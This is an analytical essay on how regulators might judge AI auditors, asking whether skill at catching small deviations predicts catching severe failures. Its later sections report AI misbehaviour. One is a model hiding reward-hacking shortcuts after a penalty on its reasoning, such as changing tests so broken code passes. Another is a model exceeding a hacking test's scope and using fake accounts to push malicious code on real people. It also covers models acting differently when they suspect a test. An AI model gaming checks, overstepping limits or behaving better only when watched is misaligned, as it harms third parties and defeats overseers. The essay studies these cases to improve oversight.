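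Even a well-informed insurer needs a law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comment that insurance probably won't work without liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that in the US, an injured person currently has to prove, in general, that the developer skipped a well-established precaution and that the precaution would have prevented the harm. For a new kind of failure, there may be no established precaution. The insurer would then pay nothing, so it would lose no money by having accepted a poor auditor.

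No insurer could cover the largest losses. A developer that cannot pay for the damage it might cause is "judgment-proof", and has too little reason to prevent losses beyond the value of its assets. Trout (2024) proposed that developers of the most powerful models should have to buy cover from the government, at prices that reflect their risk, but accepted that a government could not pay for an existential disaster either. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. This would bring in more capital, though investors would know even less about AI auditors than insurers do.

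In the 2025 paper, Trout recommends compulsory insurance only for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few largest developers. Developers could not meet the requirement by setting up their own insurers, because no outsider's money would then be at risk. Trout works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk and could gain from such a rule, although it did not fund the research.

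Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI companies partly liable for one another's catastrophes, which would give each a financial reason to monitor its rivals. Many large American law firms already insure one another through mutuals. A mutual of AI developers could use knowledge that regulators lack. Its members probably know which auditors ask hard questions, and they would have a reason to insist that their rivals hire those auditors. But they might also agree to keep audits easy, particularly if they all thought a catastrophe unlikely.

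Insurers would have a strong motive to judge auditors well, but insurance alone would not give them the evidence to do so. An insurer could collect some of that evidence by paying to have faults planted and audits repeated. If it relied on its ordinary claims instead, it would have the same problem as a regulator that judges auditors by small deviations. Even with thousands of claims over chatbots that promised customers the wrong refund, it would learn little about which auditors can recognise a model that breaks into networks.

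### Why rewarded measures decay

If the regulator based vigilant incentives on small deviations, it would rarely fail to notice a miss, because a second auditor can easily find a gap in a developer's test records that the first overlooked. But auditors would then have a reason to avoid missing small deviations, even if their search for severe failures suffered.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in their 1991 article *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, using a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the employer pays for results on the measured tasks, the worker may give less time and attention to the others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture. Weak rewards, or even a fixed wage, can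 then produce better work overall than strong rewards for the measured tasks.

Suppose two equally skilled auditors each have 100 days for an audit. For each day they spend on small deviations, they find 2% of those that remain. For each day they spend on severe failures, they find 2.5% of those that remain. At first, both spend 60 days on small deviations and 40 on severe failures. The regulator then starts rewarding auditors for finding small deviations, and one auditor moves 30 days from severe failures to small deviations.

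| | Days on small deviations | Days on severe failures | Small deviations found | Severe failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor that keeps its old plan | 60 | 40 | 70% | 64% |
| Auditor that follows the reward | 90 | 10 | 84% | 22% |

The regulator would prefer the second auditor, which now finds about a third as many severe failures as the first. A high score on small deviations might have been good evidence of skill at finding severe failures before the reward was introduced, but it may now mostly show which auditors have stopped looking for them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

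How much harm these rewards do depends on how much the search for small deviations also helps auditors find severe failures. In the example, it doesn't help at all. Rewards would do less harm if they covered only deviations that auditors find through work that could also expose something worse, such as comparing test records with computing bills.

Inspections can also shift effort, as they do at accounting firms whose staff can predict which audits will be inspected. If an AI auditor knew that inspectors read its files but never repeated its tests, it might spend more time on paperwork and less on testing.

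People can also improve a measure by hiding what it is supposed to count. A factory that pays bonuses for low injury rates gives its managers a reason to prevent injuries and a reason not to record them. If workers don't report a cut hand, to protect the team's bonus, the recorded injury rate falls and managers don't learn about the machine that caused the injury. An AI developer whose insurance premium depended on its number of logged safety lapses might likewise define a lapse more narrowly or log fewer of them. The auditor would then have fewer deviations to find, even though its skill had not changed.

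### Developers that adapt to the audit

In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated some ways a company could adapt to repeated audits. The company reports a fairness score between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, and the auditor checks some of the reports against the truth. Because a score based on a sample is never exact, the auditor objects only if the gap is too large to be chance.

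One company in the simulation exaggerates its score by 0.05, but only in rounds that it knows the auditor will not check. An audit schedule that the company knows in advance therefore never exposes it, even if the schedule was drawn at random. If the auditor kept the schedule secret, the company could no longer be sure of avoiding detection.

Another company exploits the allowance for chance by basing its report on 100 people instead of 1,000 when its true score is low. For a score of about 0.5, this raises the gap the auditor will tolerate from 0.031 to 0.098, so an exaggeration of 0.05 now passes. The auditor can stop this by treating any sample of fewer than 500 people as a violation, though that would sometimes penalise honest companies with few users.

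Burnat and Davidson wrote these strategies into the simulation, so it cannot show how often real companies would use them, but it does show why an auditor can find fewer deviations even when safety has not improved. A company that has been through several audits knows which rounds, records and sample sizes attract attention, and the deviations that remain tend to be the ones the auditor is least likely to see.

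### A training penalty that hid shortcuts

Something similar can happen when a developer trains an AI model, even if nobody intends to deceive the auditor. Training partly involves giving the model tasks and rewarding good results, and the model sometimes learns a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that broken code passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people checking a model can search this text for signs of shortcuts.

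Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

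At the start, about 11 of every 100 shortcuts were silent. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, those 100 had become 126 by the end, of which about 46 were silent, roughly four times as many as before. An auditor who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Training made reasoning that avoided the penalty more likely, and a model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them, so the model did not need a plan to hide what it was doing. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in other models.

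The result is a particular problem for judging auditors by small deviations, because the developer's training could ruin openly discussed shortcuts as a proxy. These shortcuts would look like an excellent proxy because they are common, easy to count and closely related to failures that a regulator would fear. An auditor might not know that training had ruined the proxy unless it could see how the developer had trained the model.

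Google could tell that the words had become misleading because it also looked for shortcuts in the solutions. A regulator could similarly reward auditors on one set of deviations and secretly track their performance on another that includes some planted severe faults. If scores rose on the first set but not on the second, the rewarded measure would be losing its value. But the regulator could not base licences or payments on the second set, or auditors would start to work towards that too.

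## How overlap can be defined and measured

Supporters of judging auditors by small deviations think it is fair when there is enough overlap, and the critics' best examples had very little. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can establish overlap before there are disasters to study. Safety researchers could compare minor incidents with deaths in American mines because there had been hundreds of fatal accidents. A regulator of AI auditors needs an answer while severe failures are still rare, so it needs a quantifiable definition of overlap and a way to estimate it from other evidence.

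### Overlap as a correlation

Every auditor has one detection rate for small deviations and another for severe failures. We can define overlap as the correlation between these two rates across auditors. It is 1 if the rates rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if auditors with higher detection rates for small deviations tend to have lower ones for severe failures.

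Suppose a regulator has to choose one of ten auditors, whose skill at finding severe failures follows a bell curve. If it could see their true skill and picked the best, it would on average get an auditor 1.54 standard deviations better than the typical one. If it picks the auditor with the best score on a proxy instead, the average gain is:

gain in true skill = 1.54 × correlation between the proxy and true skill

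The last column of the table assumes that the average auditor finds 50% of severe failures and that the standard deviation is 15 percentage points.

| Correlation | Gain, in standard deviations | Severe failures found by the chosen auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 68% |
| 1 | 1.54 | 73% |

With any positive correlation, choosing auditors by their skill at spotting small deviations is better than choosing at random. But at a correlation of 0.2, the regulator gets only a fifth of the possible gain, and it might do better to spend its money on re-audits or planted faults.

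A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the chosen auditor is good at finding severe failures. Ten auditors might find between 50% and 95% of small deviations and between 1% and 5% of severe failures, and rank in the same order on both. The correlation could then be perfect, and the best auditor would still miss 95% of severe failures. So the regulator also needs at least a rough idea of what share of severe failures the auditors find.

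Measuring the correlation is difficult when there are few auditors. If a regulator observes a correlation of 0.5 among ten auditors, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86. Skill at spotting small deviations would be an excellent proxy for skill at preventing large failures if the true figure were near the top of that range, but choosing auditors by it would be worse than choosing at random if the figure were near the bottom. With five auditors, the most that Connecticut's pilot may approve, the interval would be −0.68 to 0.96. It would take about 57 auditors to narrow it to between 0.28 and 0.67.

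Luck in the scores makes overlap look smaller than it is. Suppose each auditor faces 20 planted small deviations and 20 planted severe faults, and that auditors differ on both as much as they do in the table. Luck would account for about a third of the variation in each score, and a true correlation of 0.8 would on average appear as about 0.53. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how noisy the scores are, but the corrected figure is even less certain than the uncorrected one.

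### A model of where an auditor looks

A correlation summarises a group of auditors but doesn't explain why one of them might be good at finding small problems and bad at finding large ones. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model tests of whether an AI system has dangerous abilities, which helps explain this.

The model puts all dangerous abilities on a single scale, y, from harmless to catastrophic. An auditor has a set of tests aimed at different points on the scale. Tests aimed above the system's true level never find anything. Tests aimed at or below it sometimes succeed, and the auditor's sensitivity, r(y), measures how good its tests are at level y. The auditor's estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test detects, so the estimate may be too low but is never too high.

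Now suppose that the regulator has set a danger threshold, y\*, and that a system's true level, yₜ, is above it. The chance that the auditor detects the crossing is:

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from y\* to yₜ

This comes from cutting the range between y\* and yₜ into thin slices of width du. In each slice, the auditor's tests have a chance of about r(u)du of detecting the danger and 1 − r(u)du of missing it. The auditor misses the crossing only if it misses in every slice. If misses in different slices are independent, multiplying their chances gives the exponential.

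The result of the formula doesn't depend on the auditor's sensitivity below the threshold y\*. If a test detects an ability below the threshold, the auditor still doesn't know whether the system has crossed it. An auditor could therefore become ten times better at detecting minor dangers without becoming more likely to detect a severe one.

In an invented example, two auditors divide their effort differently:

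| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity up to level 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity above level 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of detecting that a system at level 2 has passed level 1 | 86% | 39% |
| Chance of detecting that a system at level 6 has passed level 5 | 10% | 63% |

A regulator that graded the auditors on the level 2 system would choose auditor A, which would miss nine out of ten systems at level 6. The model does not connect an auditor's sensitivity at one level with its sensitivity at another. To claim that overlap is high is to add the assumption that auditors with good tests below the threshold usually have good tests above it too.

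Bova and colleagues similarly compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When both covered the whole scale evenly and the threshold was in the middle, even the weaker set had a better than 90% chance of eventually detecting a crossing. They then assumed that testing almost stopped a little above the threshold, perhaps because nobody had the money to design harder tests. The stronger set now missed about 10% of crossings and the weaker one 40%. When they moved the threshold past the point where testing dropped off, both sets missed more than 80%, so the large difference between them at lower levels barely mattered.

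Sensitivity may also change with the level of danger for reasons outside the auditor's control. A more capable system might deliberately underperform on tests, which would make severe dangers harder to find. But some severe dangers could be easier to find than minor ones. A system slightly capable of deception may deceive people only in situations that suit it, while a very capable one may do so in many, which would make its deception easier to find, at least until it learns to deceive the auditor as well.

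Tests below the threshold can also show that danger is rising. An auditor that tested only above the threshold would give the regulator no warning until a system had crossed it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between severe dangers and those close to what current systems can do. A regulator has good reason to want both skills but should test for them separately.

The model leaves out false alarms, and real dangers don't all fit on one scale. Filing safety reports late, for example, departs from a norm, but it is hard to say what level of dangerous ability that corresponds to. Bova and colleagues also looked at published tests by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that it would be difficult to work out real sensitivities from such results. For now, the formula is more useful for explaining how overlap can fail than for measuring it.

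### The heart drugs that killed patients

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Because it can take years to find out whether a drug saves lives, they often measure something that changes sooner, such as whether a tumour has grown. This substitute outcome is called a surrogate endpoint, and relying on one has sometimes been disastrous.

People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs encainide and flecainide because they suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. Doctors first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, and only then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

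The trial stopped early, after following patients for an average of ten months. By then, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, the drugs multiplied the risk of death from an irregular heartbeat by 3.6, though doctors had hoped they would prevent such deaths.

In CAST and its sequel, patients whose irregular beats were easy to suppress with a drug had about a third fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular heartbeats than those whose beats were hard to suppress, even after researchers adjusted for differences such as earlier heart failure. Doctors could therefore use the response to a drug to help estimate a patient's risk, but they could not save the patient by continuing the drug.

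A regulator could mistake a correlation between finding small deviations and finding severe failures for evidence that getting better at the first improves the second. The correlation across auditors is enough if the regulator only wants to choose between existing auditors. If it wants to train or reward them, it needs to know whether a change that helps them find more small deviations also helps them find more severe failures, which may not be true even if the correlation is high. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because auditors who know how the regulator chooses have a reason to work on their scores.

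CAST also shows how easily people can apply a result too widely. The review argues that doctors extended its warning to many kinds of heart disease, although the trial enrolled only people with a recent heart attack and frequent irregular beats. Similarly, even if small deviations proved a bad proxy in audits of safety paperwork, they might still be a good one in tests of hacking ability.

### Prentice's criteria

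Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict standard for calling something a surrogate. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers check this with four criteria. Suppose the treatment is a training course for auditors, the surrogate is their detection rate for small deviations, and the true outcome is their detection rate for severe failures. The criteria then become:

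1. The course changes the detection rate for small deviations.
2. The course changes the detection rate for severe failures.
3. Auditors who find more small deviations also tend to find more severe failures.
4. Once we know how many small deviations an auditor finds, knowing whether it took the course tells us nothing more about how many severe failures it finds.

The fourth criterion is the central one. Suppose that untrained auditors who find 70% of small deviations find 40% of severe failures. If the training course brings other auditors up to 70% on small deviations, the criterion requires that they also find 40% of severe failures. If they find only 25%, the course has raised their scores without giving them the skill that usually goes with those scores.

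In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) explain why these criteria are hard to use. The second requires clear evidence that the treatment affects the true outcome, and someone who has that evidence hardly needs a surrogate. The fourth requires researchers to show that a difference does not exist. A small study often misses a real difference, so a bad surrogate could pass because the study was small.

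Other statisticians suggested calculating what share of a treatment's effect works through the surrogate:

share explained = 1 − (effect that remains after allowing for the surrogate) / (total effect)

In data from two large ovarian cancer trials, the share of the treatment's effect on survival explained by the surrogate came to 134%. The total effect was 0.149 on the researchers' scale for survival, and −0.051 after they adjusted for the surrogate. A share above 100% makes no sense, so doctors could not use the figure to judge how far to trust the surrogate.

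### Validation across many trials

Buyse and colleagues recommended looking at many trials together and asking separately whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the true outcome, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the true outcome by a predictable amount. They answered each question with R², the share of the variation in one variable that can be predicted from another. With only one predictor, R² is the square of the correlation.

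In ovarian cancer, the time until the disease got worse was accepted as a surrogate for survival because R² was 0.89 for patients and 0.94 for treatment effects. In an eye disease that causes gradual loss of sight, vision after six months was a poor substitute for vision after a year, with an R² of 0.48 for patients and 0.69 for treatment effects.

A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare but be almost useless for predicting how well a treatment works. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, discuss breast cancer patients who took drugs before surgery. Patients with no cancer remaining at surgery had less than half the risk of a later relapse, death or similar event that other patients had. Yet across 12 trials, a drug's effect on the share of patients with no remaining cancer barely predicted its effect on those later events.

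| Surrogate | True outcome | Data | R² for treatment effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until ovarian cancer gets worse | Survival | 50 hospitals and trials | 0.94 |
| Sight after six months | Sight after a year | 36 hospitals | 0.69 |
| Survival without a return of breast cancer | Survival | 8 trials | 0.85 |
| No breast cancer left at surgery | Survival without a relapse or similar event | 12 trials | 0.03 |
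| Time until bowel cancer gets worse, older trials | Survival | 10 trials | 0.98 |
| Time until bowel cancer gets worse, later trials | Survival | 22 trials | 0.46 |

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate may work for patients but not for treatments, and each could apply to auditors.

- The treatment may affect the true outcome directly, as when a drug shrinks tumours but is also poisonous. A reward for finding small deviations could likewise take staff away from the search for severe failures.
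- Something else may influence both outcomes. Healthier patients do better on everything, and auditors with more money may find more of everything, even if the two kinds of search have nothing else in common.
- People may respond to the surrogate. Doctors often give stronger treatment to patients who still have cancer at surgery, which can cancel out the advantage of the others. If a regulator sent experts to help every auditor with a low score, those auditors might soon find as many severe failures as the rest. The score would then look useless, although it had correctly identified who needed help.

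The bowel cancer figures show that a good surrogate can also become less reliable. When patients had few treatment options after their disease got worse, the time until that happened predicted survival almost perfectly. It predicted survival much less well once better treatments for that stage became available. AI systems and audit methods change faster than cancer treatment, so a regulator would have to keep measuring overlap.

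To validate small deviations in this way, a regulator would need many experiments in which only some auditors received a new method, course or reward. Each experiment would have to measure both detection rates, probably with planted faults. Ten such experiments would be an ambitious programme but may be too few. In simulations of ten trials by Buyse and colleagues, their preferred statistical model failed to produce an answer 18% of the time when the trials differed a lot and 56% of the time when they differed little. With 50 trials, it failed at most 2% of the time.

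The ovarian cancer data had the same shortage, since they came from only four trials. The researchers therefore treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, giving 50 units in total. A regulator could similarly compare teams within audit firms. If 50 teams showed a correlation of 0.5, the plausible range would shrink to between 0.26 and 0.68. But teams at the same firm share tools and training, so 50 of them would provide less evidence than 50 independent auditors.

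Researchers must assume that the next treatment will behave like the earlier ones, however many trials they have. Buyse and colleagues call this assumption a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology. For auditors, it would rest on an understanding of how each method finds faults.

### When a better score means a worse auditor

CAST is an example of what Chen, Geng and Jia named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better true outcome, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse. Knowing the first two facts is therefore not enough to predict whether the treatment will help or harm. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets several of the formal definitions.

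The auditor that moved 30 of its 100 days from severe failures to small deviations was in this position. Its score went up, but it found only about a third as many severe failures as before. This could happen even in an industry where the highest-scoring auditors are also the best at finding severe failures because they have more staff for everything.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested for spotting the danger in advance. A regulator planning to reward small deviations could ask:

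- Might the reward harm the search for severe failures in some way that the score doesn't capture?
- Might the link between the score and severe failures exist only because of something else, such as an auditor's budget?
- Might the reward improve the score at some auditors, while the score matters for severe failures only at others? For example, it might mostly help firms that check documents, when the link holds only for firms that test models.

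The proxy is safer to use if the answer to all three questions is "probably not". The answers are matters of judgement, and a regulator that likes its own scheme may be too quick to answer no.

Statisticians can also use past trials to estimate the risk of a surrogate paradox. In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain that this risk depends on the size of the effects as well as the correlation between them. As an invented example, suppose that auditing reforms have no effect on the detection rate for severe failures on average, and that one reform raises the detection rate for small deviations by one standard deviation more than the average reform does. If the reforms' effects on the two rates have a correlation of 0.2, this reform has a 42% chance of making auditors worse at finding severe failures. At a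 correlation of 0.8, the chance is 9%. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues add that the risk can differ between groups of patients. Similarly, a reform that is safe at large audit firms might still do harm at small ones.

### Estimating overlap from graded severity

A regulator can estimate overlap before many disasters have happened, but any estimate must rely on an assumption in place of the missing data. One approach is to sort problems by how close they came to disaster, look for a pattern as they get more serious, and extrapolate it to the most severe cases.

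Road safety researchers use near misses to estimate how often crashes will happen. For each near miss, they calculate the time to collision, the number of seconds left before the two vehicles would have hit each other if neither had changed course. A crash is a case in which that time reaches zero. Suppose cameras at a junction record 1,000 near misses a year with less than 2 seconds to spare, 100 with less than 1.5 seconds, 10 with less than 1 second and 1 with less than half a second. Each half second less cuts the number by a factor of ten, so we would expect a crash about once in ten years, even if the cameras have never recorded one.

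Some road safety studies use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the rarest and largest events, to fit a curve to the closest near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists among the method's advantages that it needs no crash data and, unlike Heinrich's triangle, doesn't assume a fixed ratio between near misses and crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier work in which the method predicted crashes more accurately than ordinary regression. Researchers have also applied it to data from self-driving cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026).

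The method estimates how often crashes happen, but a regulator of auditors could extrapolate in the same way to estimate how often an auditor would notice the equivalent of a crash. If an auditor notices 90% of cases in which a model finds a password, 80% of those in which it enters one machine and 70% of those in which it reaches a second, we might guess that the auditor would notice about 60% of the models that can take over a whole network.

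This assumes that detection changes smoothly as problems become more severe, with no sudden drop beyond the last level measured. Auditor A in the earlier example breaks that assumption. Its sensitivity is 2 at every level up to 5, so a regulator would expect it to detect 86% of level 6 systems that have passed level 5, but it actually detects 10%. The problems must also be the same type at every level, which is Bellamy's condition for learning from small accidents.

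The choice of which near misses to include also affects the result. If researchers include too many mild ones, these shape the curve more than the dangerous ones do, and if they include too few, they have little data. Liu (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, warns that an arbitrary cut-off can bias the estimate and proposes estimating it from the data. A regulator choosing its own cut-off might be able to make the overlap look as large as it wanted.

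### Planting both kinds of fault

A more direct approach is to plant small deviations and severe faults in the same test and calculate the correlation between auditors' scores on the two kinds. The regulator then doesn't need a curve, because it observes both detection rates. But it must assume that auditors use the same methods to find planted severe faults as they would to find real ones, and find them about as easily.

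Software research gives reason to question this assumption. *IBIR* (2020) used a standard tool to plant 100 bugs for each real bug, and fewer than 1% of the real bugs had a planted counterpart that the same test would reveal. An earlier study by Just and colleagues found counterparts for 73%. Its figure was probably higher because it used far more planted bugs and close matches are rare. A regulator that can plant only 20 faults should therefore be more concerned about the lower figure.

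Choosing planted faults carefully can make them more like real ones. IBIR is a tool that uses reports of real bugs to decide what to plant and where. In one comparison, the bugs it planted had an average similarity to the real ones of 0.24, compared with 0.11 for the standard tool. The comparison comes from the tool's own developers, and 0.24 is still low, but the result supports basing planted faults on reports of real incidents.

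Planted faults may also be too simple. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) reports the criticism that most real bugs need fixes in several places, whereas researchers often plant bugs that change only one place. Tools that do well on such bugs may be specialised for them. One compromise is to combine several small changes into a single bug. For an AI audit, the regulator could combine a test environment left connected to the internet, a monitor left switched off, and a model that can exploit both. An auditor might find each problem separately and still not realise what they make possible together.

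The results may not last, because people learn from the test. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes programmers who began to write stronger tests because they expected planted bugs. This helps if the new tests also catch real bugs. But auditors could prepare for the severe faults that the regulator tends to plant, and the correlation would then rise even if they were no better at finding other severe faults.

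### Tracing how an auditor found each problem

A regulator with only a few auditors could study their methods instead of their scores. For each problem that an auditor reports, it would record which step of the audit exposed it. It could then repeat a test with planted faults while leaving out one method at a time. The figures here are invented:

| Methods the auditor may use | Small deviations found | Severe faults found |
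|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80% | 50% |
| All except the document checklist | 35% | 49% |
| All except comparing test records with computing bills | 72% | 20% |

The checklist accounts for most of this auditor's score on small deviations but hardly helps it find severe faults. It finds those mostly through the computing bills, which add only eight percentage points to its score on small deviations. A regulator could therefore learn more by counting only the deviations that the auditor found through the bills. It could work this out from a single auditor, whereas a correlation requires many.

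The result holds only if a method works as well against real severe failures as it does in the test. A developer hiding a training run has a reason to tamper with its computing bills, unlike one that has merely lost some test records. The regulator also has to assume that the auditor will use the same methods on real clients. An auditor that compares bills during a test may skip this step when it is slow and the client is impatient.

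Tracing is the closest equivalent to the biology that justifies doctors' trust in a surrogate for a new drug. If the regulator knows why a method exposes both small and severe problems, it has some reason to expect the link to hold next year. A correlation alone might come from large budgets or from luck.

### Learning from past cases

A regulator could use severe failures that have already come to light to check whether auditors with high scores on small deviations would have caught them. If the developer has kept a copy of the system from before anyone noticed the problem, the regulator could give it to several auditors without telling them what it contains. Otherwise, the regulator could use old audit reports to compare the auditors who caught a failure with those who missed it.

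Testing auditors on real past failures avoids the question of whether a planted fault is realistic. But the regulator must assume that future failures will resemble past ones and that undiscovered failures resemble known ones. The second assumption is doubtful, because known failures may be the ones that were easiest to find. The auditors must also not recognise the case, and a well-known incident would be hard to disguise.

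There are too few past cases to measure overlap precisely. An auditor that caught five of ten past failures could have a true detection rate anywhere between 19% and 81%. Past cases are more useful for checking the other methods. If auditors who find more planted severe faults also tend to catch more past failures, the regulator has better reason to trust the planted faults, and it can plant as many as its budget allows. If there is no link, the planted faults may be unrealistic, and the regulator learns this without waiting for a new disaster.

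Supporters are therefore right that a regulator can begin to measure overlap before there is data from disasters, at least for kinds of failure that somebody can already describe. Critics can reply that none of these methods covers failures that nobody has described, so a high measured overlap would not be evidence that auditors could find them.

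## What AI evidence shows about overlap

Nobody has yet measured, across a group of AI auditors, whether those better at spotting small deviations are also better at preventing large failures. Researchers have gathered related evidence on whether AI models that misbehave in small ways also misbehave severely, and on whether auditors that are good at finding one kind of fault are also good at finding others.

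### Small and severe misbehaviour in models

The best-known evidence that a narrow fault can spread comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They took models already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing code with security holes. As expected, the models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. It was most pronounced in GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

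If ordinary models work the same way, small deviations and severe failures could share a cause, just as bad management can lead to both loose tools and deaths on a building site. But the effect depended on context. When Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material, the models did not misbehave broadly. An auditor who only counted security holes might therefore give two models the same score when only one had become dangerous in other ways.

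The experiment also doesn't show whether a model with few small faults is less likely to have severe ones. Teaching a model one fault can bring others with it, but a model that writes secure code may have picked up a severe fault from another source. Betley and colleagues also introduced the fault deliberately, whereas most small faults in commercial models arise by accident and may have many unrelated causes.

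Google's Gemini 4 Argon seems to have misbehaved in small ways but not in severe ones. In rare cases during training, it tried to game its grading, but according to Dragan and Popa, it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two ways of running such tests on Google's models. One places the model in simulated workplaces, and the other sets traps based on real code from Google's alignment research.

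This is weak evidence against a link, because Argon rarely gamed its grading. If gaming and sabotage did go together, we would expect such a model not to sabotage anything. A better test would compare many models that cheat at very different rates. The public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 shows a wide enough range of cheating rates, but that range doesn't show whether the models that cheat most also do worst on graver hazards. Even if they did, a handful of models would be too few to show how strong the link is.

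It also matters which small faults we count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. This definition covers both trivial shortcuts and one of the most serious incidents so far. AISI uses another AI model to look for cheating in its test records, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

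That incident happened in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)).

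Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in simulation, where nobody could get hurt. Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, as it had in the real incident. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

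This is the most useful evidence for judging models by harmless deviations, because the misbehaviour in the simulations closely resembled misbehaviour that had affected real people. It also fits Bellamy's condition that small accidents are informative when they involve the same hazard as large ones. But the investigators built their simulations after the incident and knew what to recreate, whereas a regulator would have to choose its tests beforehand.

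### Models that suspect a test

A model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere if it acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties overseers rely on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

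A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently as a result. Anthropic has tried to measure how often it does, using tools that read signals inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, an AI judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is, or by how much.

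A reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that awareness of being tested sometimes made Google's models behave more safely and sometimes less, as when a model thought it was being tested on its ability to deceive and tried to pass. Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the instructions reduced sabotage. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated hacking test. According to XenoSpectrum, one explanation is better training and the other is greater awareness of being tested.

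A hypothetical example shows how a model's awareness of being tested could mislead an auditor. Model A cheats on 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and 10% otherwise. Model B cheats on 3% of tasks either way. If model A suspects a test 90% of the time during an audit, the auditor will see it cheat on 1.9% of tasks and rank it as safer than model B. In real work, if neither model suspects a test, model A will cheat more than three times as often as model B.

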